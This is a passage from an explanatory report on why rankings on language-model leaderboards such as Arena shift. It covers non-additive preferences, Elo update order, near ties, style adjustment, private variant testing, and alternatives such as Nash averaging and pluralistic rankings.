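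There is little direct evidence on how often people's preferences between single answers cycle. The artificial datasets had cycles built in, and a model can do well on the benchmarks without representing cycles. Rates measured on real answers come mostly from AI judges, which produced true cycles on at most 2.9% of prompts in the AlpacaEval study described earlier. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also looks for violations of transitivity in UltraFeedback and another dataset, but it counts every case where A is preferred to B and B to C but A is not preferred to C, which can include ties. On people's votes from Arena, arrows for whole models hardly improved predictions, but pooling over prompts may have hidden cycles between single answers. To measure how often those cycles occur, researchers would need the same people to compare all three pairs among three answers to a prompt, several times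 each.

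## Why leaderboard ranks shift and what to publish

Language models can change rank on a leaderboard even when the models themselves stay the same. One reason is non-additive preferences, which make each model's score depend on which models it was compared with. Other causes, such as near ties and private testing, would remain even if one score per model described annotators' preferences perfectly.

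### How the choice of pairs can decide the order

Suppose model A beats model B, B beats model C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If the three pairs have equal numbers of votes, every model wins half its votes, and Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score.

Now suppose A–B and B–C each collect ten times as many votes as C–A. The fitted scores have to reproduce each model's total wins, and by symmetry A ends up as far above B as B is above C. If that gap is x in log-odds, A's predicted wins match its actual wins when

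10 × σ(x) + σ(2x) = 10 × 0.6 + 0.4

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. The solution is x ≈ 0.30, or about 53 Elo points. A therefore stands about 105 points above C, and the scores predict that A will win 65% of their votes, although C actually wins 60%. Moving the heavy voting to other pairs puts a different model first.

| Pairs with ten times the votes | Order | Gap between neighbors |
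|---|---|---|
| None | Three-way tie | 0 |
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 53 points |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | 53 points |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | 53 points |

More votes in the same proportions would narrow the error bars around these gaps but leave the gaps themselves unchanged. Chiang and colleagues' weighting for uneven sampling, described earlier, would cancel the imbalance and restore the tie. If the site never shows C against A, however, the weighting cannot help. The scores then fit the other two pairs exactly, and the gaps grow to 70 points.

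Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove a general version of this result. They define final Elo ratings as those at which every player's expected change from the next game is zero. If the schedule of pairings stays fixed and links all the players, exactly one set of final ratings exists, even when the results contain cycles. But if the results are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings.

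The proof uses schedules without loops, where only one chain of matchups links any two players, so the difference between their ratings must equal the sum of the log-odds along that chain. When results are not additive, two chains between the same players can have different sums, so schedules that use different chains can produce different rating gaps. Hamilton and colleagues also link this dependence on the schedule to an earlier finding that ratings may never settle if the organizer keeps choosing opponents by their current ratings.

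The theorem does not require a cycle. In the earlier weakly transitive example, the order changed with the baseline because comparing every model with one baseline is a schedule without loops.

The effect on Arena is probably much smaller than in the 60% example. If the remainders in a three-model cycle were as large as Xing's results imply, each favorite would win 52% of the time, and the same ten-to-one imbalance would create gaps of about 12 points. On a full leaderboard, each model meets dozens of opponents, so remainders in opposite directions should partly cancel.

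### Update order, near ties and single votes

Elo ratings also depend on the order of the votes. In *Elo Uncovered* (2024), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues simulated 1,000 votes between two models, shuffled them up to 10,000 times and recalculated the ratings after each shuffle. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the votes. But when the models were nearly even, a single ordering often ranked the worse one higher, and the average ratings settled only after about 100 reorderings.

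Real Arena votes showed the same pattern. Claude 1 beat Claude 2.1 in 59% of votes and stayed ahead at every setting. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 beat the June version in only 51%, and a single sequence of updates did not rank the two reliably.

The size of the update constant K explains much of this. If two equal models are compared repeatedly with K at 32, the gap between their ratings fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 75 points, while a true win rate of 51% corresponds to a gap of only 7 points. A smaller K reduces the fluctuation, but the ratings take longer to reach their final values. In one simulation with K at 1, A won 75% of its votes against B, and B won 51% against C, but C's average rating was 19 points higher than B's.

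A and C never met in the simulation, so its results could not contain a cycle, although Boubdir and colleagues present such cases as failures of transitivity. More likely, the ratings had not converged. A was only 153 points above B, while a 75% win rate implies a gap of 191. Fitting Bradley-Terry to all the votes at once, as Arena has done since December 2023, removes the effects of both vote order and K.

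A multidimensional rating system does not remove sampling noise. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The intervals were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but someone who saw only the ranks would have thought one copy was clearly better.

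When two models are this close, a few votes can decide first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast way to find the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. Removing 0.003% of the votes in Arena data changed the top model. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* gives the count as two out of 57,477.

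For a model with 3,000 votes in close matchups, removing one vote moves the score by roughly 0.1 Elo points. If removing two votes changes the leader, the top two models must have been almost exactly tied, and their error bars would already have shown that. The method also searches for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two at random would rarely change the leader.

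The finding matters more for manipulation, because someone who wants to change the leader can act deliberately rather than at random. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* extends this kind of check to adding votes, flipping them and removing whole models. Since September 2025, Arena has discarded votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

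### Style, prompts and voters

People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. If extra length adds 0.2 to a model's log-odds against otherwise equal rivals, for example, it raises the model's rating by 35 points. LMSYS (2024) introduced style control to separate this effect from the rest of the score:

log-odds that A beats B = A's score − B's score + effect of the difference in style

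The style term covers response length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. The fit estimates the term's coefficients and the models' scores together from the votes. On hard prompts, adjusting for style moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first and Llama 3.1 405B up to third.

The adjusted scores may be wrong. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and the adjustment then removes part of a real advantage. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena found a different effect for search and made plain Bradley-Terry the default on its search leaderboard. *RSI Arena* estimates style coefficients from its own votes instead of copying Arena's, and reports ratings with and without the adjustment.

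A change in the prompts can move scores too. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time in English, and B beats A 60% of the time in other languages. The shift in languages alone would then cut A's overall lead from 36 Elo points to 9.

The problem is worse when some models leave before the prompts change. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, the first 1,000 mostly on one kind of task and the rest mostly on another. When one model left after the first half, the final ranking differed from the ranking when all four stayed. They chose win rates that varied sharply by task (one model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second), so the simulation shows that retirement can distort ranks, but not how much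 it does so on Arena. Retirement is common on Arena, where 205 of the 243 public models they tracked had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

Voters also change. In the battles that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyzes, 17.0% of votes are "both are bad" and 18.7% are ties. The paper accounts for changes in prompts, models and the site's interface, and attributes the rest of the rise in "both are bad" votes to the voters.

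If a leaderboard counts both kinds of vote that pick no winner as half a win, stricter voters shrink the gaps between models. Suppose A wins 64% of the votes that pick a winner. If the votes that pick no winner rise from 20% to 40% of the total, A's lead falls from 79 points to 59. This can distort comparisons between models from different periods, though it would not reverse the order of two models that voters judged in the same period.

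### Private variants and uneven sampling

The most public dispute about Arena is over which models get published scores. Singh and colleagues found that some labs had privately tested many versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that submits models to Arena. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

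Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. With 3,000 votes per variant in close matchups, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would on average score about 14 points too high. Arena, in its reply to the paper, estimated the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. On the leaderboard described earlier, where 63 points separate the first and tenth models, 11 points amounts to one or two places.

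Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but the paper gives two incompatible figures: about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 points for 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, objects that the simulation draws the variants' scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, and that this spread determines the gain. It also says the simulation doesn't separate luck in the votes from real differences between variants. Arena's estimate is more credible for the gain from luck alone.

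Real variants of a model do differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena considers helping a lab find its best version part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues argue that testing several versions and choosing the best rewards labs for fitting the preferences of Arena's voters and favors labs that test more versions. Both points can be true, since the chosen version may really be better on Arena but no better elsewhere.

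Llama 4 shows why it matters which version of a model a leaderboard scores. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version Arena tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version and said its policy was to publish only the released model's score. Willison objected that this did not address the incentive to test dozens of versions and keep only the best.

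Arena also shows some models far more often than others. In early 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI reached 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for those from the smaller company Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Uneven sampling affects only the scores' precision if results are additive, but otherwise it also changes the scores themselves, as in the 60% example.

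Frequent appearances also give a lab more data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on Arena.

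### What extra dimensions could fix

Extra numbers per model address only the first cause in this table.

| Cause | Example of its size | Would extra numbers per model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven pairing with non-additive results | 53 points in a 60% cycle, 12 in a 52% cycle | Yes, if the relevant pairs have enough votes |
| Order of Elo updates | Fluctuations of about 75 points with K at 32 | No |
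| Sampling noise | 17 points between identical copies | No, they would add noise |
| Answer style | A move into a tie for first place | No, the fit needs data on the answers |
| Changing prompts or voters | A lead falling from 36 points to 9 | Rarely, because the pattern itself changes |
| Private variants | About 11 points for 50 tests | No |

An analyst could correct for uneven pairing by fitting vector Elo, using it to predict every matchup, and averaging each model's predicted log-odds over all opponents with equal weight. In the 60% example, this restores the three-way tie if C–A has enough votes for a reliable estimate. On Arena, richer rating models predicted hidden pairs worse than Bradley-Terry did, so this correction could easily add more error than it removed.

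### Rank ranges, fresh votes and direct comparisons

The simplest remedy for near ties is to publish the uncertainty. Arena now lists a raw rank without ties and a rank spread next to each score, using a method announced on the LMArena blog in November 2025. The spread runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

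| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1492 to 1508 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1495 | 1487 to 1503 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1480 | 1472 to 1488 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 1460 | 1452 to 1468 | 4 |

Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In this invented example, A and C would count as tied because both could be second, although A's interval lies entirely above C's. Scores and their intervals are therefore better than rank spreads for comparing two models.

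The intervals account for sampling noise, but not for the effects of style, uneven pairing or changing voters. They may also be too narrow. If correlated votes cause the extra variance that Bakshi and colleagues found, intervals calculated as if votes were independent should be about 31% wider.

Scoring a model only on votes cast after the lab has chosen it removes the luck that comes from picking the highest-scoring variant. Since September 2025, Arena has taken a weaker step, marking a model that it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has enough votes from after its release. If the earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point gain from selection to about 7. Singh and colleagues would go further, with a limit such as three private variants at a time and a ban on withholding any variant's score.

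To compare two particular models, direct votes between them are better than any ranking, because they do not depend on other opponents or assume additivity. Direct votes are most useful for sibling models, because plain scores underestimate the better one's margin. Testing every pair this way would be impractical. At the roughly 260 votes per pair that Bakshi and colleagues suggest, 129 models would need more than 2 million votes, spread evenly across the pairs.

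### Separate scores for prompts and styles

Scores by type of prompt help readers whose use differs from the average. They also show whether a model's rank changed because it improved on particular tasks or because the mix of prompts changed. Arena has separate rankings for eight occupational fields and for expert prompts. Expert prompts make up only 5.5% of all prompts, so the intervals in that ranking are about four times as wide as on the full leaderboard.

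A leaderboard could average the category scores with fixed weights so that changes in the mix don't alter the overall order. Each model would still get one score, but everyone could see the weights and argue about them. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* instead predicts scores for each prompt.

Publishing scores both with and without style adjustment is better than choosing one. A reader who wants the answers people like should use the unadjusted score. The adjusted score suits someone who plans to control length and formatting themselves, for instance by instructing the model.

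### Ratings that ignore copies

A lab can also affect other models' ranks by entering near-copies of its own model. In the 60% cycle, suppose A's lab adds an identical copy of A and all pairs have equal votes. C now has two opponents it usually beats, and B has two it usually loses to. Although no model has changed, Bradley-Terry now puts C about 17 points above A and B about 17 points below A.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to prevent this, in the paper that introduced vector Elo. The method has three steps:

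1. Treat the matchup matrix as a game in which two players each choose a language model, and the log-odds are the payoff.
2. Find the mixture of models that no single model can beat on average. If several mixtures qualify, choose the most evenly spread one.
3. Score each model by its average log-odds against that mixture.

In the 60% cycle, each model has a third of the mixture and a score of zero. Adding a copy of A splits A's third into a sixth for each and leaves every score at zero.

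If one model beats all the others, it makes up the whole mixture, and the other models' scores depend only on how they do against it. The method then works like a leaderboard with one baseline. In the weakly transitive example, that baseline is A, so C ranks second even though B usually beats C.

As in the earlier three-answer example, a small change in one close matchup can also change the mixture abruptly. A leaderboard with many near ties at the top would therefore need error bars on its Nash averages as well.

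*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Siqi Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends equilibrium ratings to prompts, using a game in which one player chooses prompts and two choose models. The ratings are robust to copies of prompts as well as copies of models, so repeating a popular kind of question should not by itself raise the ratings of models that answer it well. This is useful when someone floods a leaderboard with similar prompts, but it also discards information about how often people ask each kind of question. A developer choosing one model for the general public may want the ratings to reflect that frequency.

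### Protecting groups of users

An accurate ranking of average preferences can still differ from what many people prefer. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example of six models that 60% of users rank a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank in reverse. Bradley-Terry ranks them a to f, so someone in the minority who tries the top three gets their three least favorite models.

The researchers also construct a second population that has the same win rate as the first for every pair, and in which everyone's favorite is a, b or c. No method that uses only the vote totals, including vector Elo and Nash averaging, can tell the two populations apart. Distinguishing them requires data on which votes came from the same person.

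In the first population, the ranking violates local stability because 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, and the limit for a top three is one third. Replacing c with f in the top three fixes this.

Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm builds such a list in rounds, each adding models that suit users whom the earlier choices served badly. For a list of k models, it guarantees that no outside model attracts more than about 16/k of users, which is informative only when k is above 16. The guarantee for a full ranking is weaker, at about 64/k.

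The method did better in their simulations than these guarantees suggest. They built an artificial population from the rankings of 20 Arena models on the 20 largest prompt categories. When users within a category mostly agreed, Bradley-Terry failed the standard for the top four and the top five. With moderate disagreement it failed only for the top five, and with strong disagreement it did not fail. The method's rankings met the standard in every case.

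The algorithm cannot use existing Arena votes because it has to choose which comparisons to show each user. It also needs more comparisons per person as the list gets longer, and Arena's early votes averaged fewer than three per user.

Even ranking models by average benefit to users takes repeated comparisons. Suppose 30% of users prefer A to B by 3 in log-odds, and the other 70% prefer B by 1. A's average advantage is 0.2, but it wins only 47% of the votes, because votes barely distinguish a strong preference from a moderate one. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how often the same user must compare the same two models on the same task to reveal such differences. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average benefit between two models. A version of the method that randomly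 varies the number of comparisons needs a constant number on average.

### Choosing what to publish

Every leaderboard can start by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all its votes, and publish the scores with intervals, rank ranges and vote counts. It should also state how it treats ties and style, and which period the votes cover. Anything more should depend on the test results.

| Test result | What it justifies publishing |
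|---|---|
| The votes are consistent with additive results, or richer models do not improve predictions of held-out votes | One score per model |
| The order changes when every compared pair gets equal weight | Both orders, with a warning about the models that switch places |
| Direct votes on a pair clearly contradict the scores | That pair's win rate and number of votes |
| Richer models predict random held-out votes better, but not hidden pairs | Observed win rates for well-sampled pairs, and no new predictions for the rest |
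| Richer models predict both hidden pairs and later votes better | A table of predicted win rates beside the scores |
| All three matchups in a cycle pass a test that allows for the search | A shared rank for the three models, with their results |
| Separate scores for prompt types predict held-out votes better | A ranking for each type, and an overall score with fixed weights |
| Too many users prefer one outside model to the whole top k | A pluralistic ranking beside the average one |

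These results can occur together, and each justifies publishing only what its own row lists. For example, rejecting additivity does not justify announcing a cycle, and confirming a cycle among three weak models does not justify replacing the other models' scores. In the first row, the leaderboard can still report the typical error in its predicted win rates.

If richer models prove worth using, the leaderboard should publish the win rates they predict, not the coordinates of the arrows, which are arbitrary. If labs enter many near-copies of a model, the leaderboard should publish Nash averaging results beside the scores, whether or not the votes contain a cycle. The method in the last row of the table requires several comparisons from each user, so a site has to plan for it before collecting votes.
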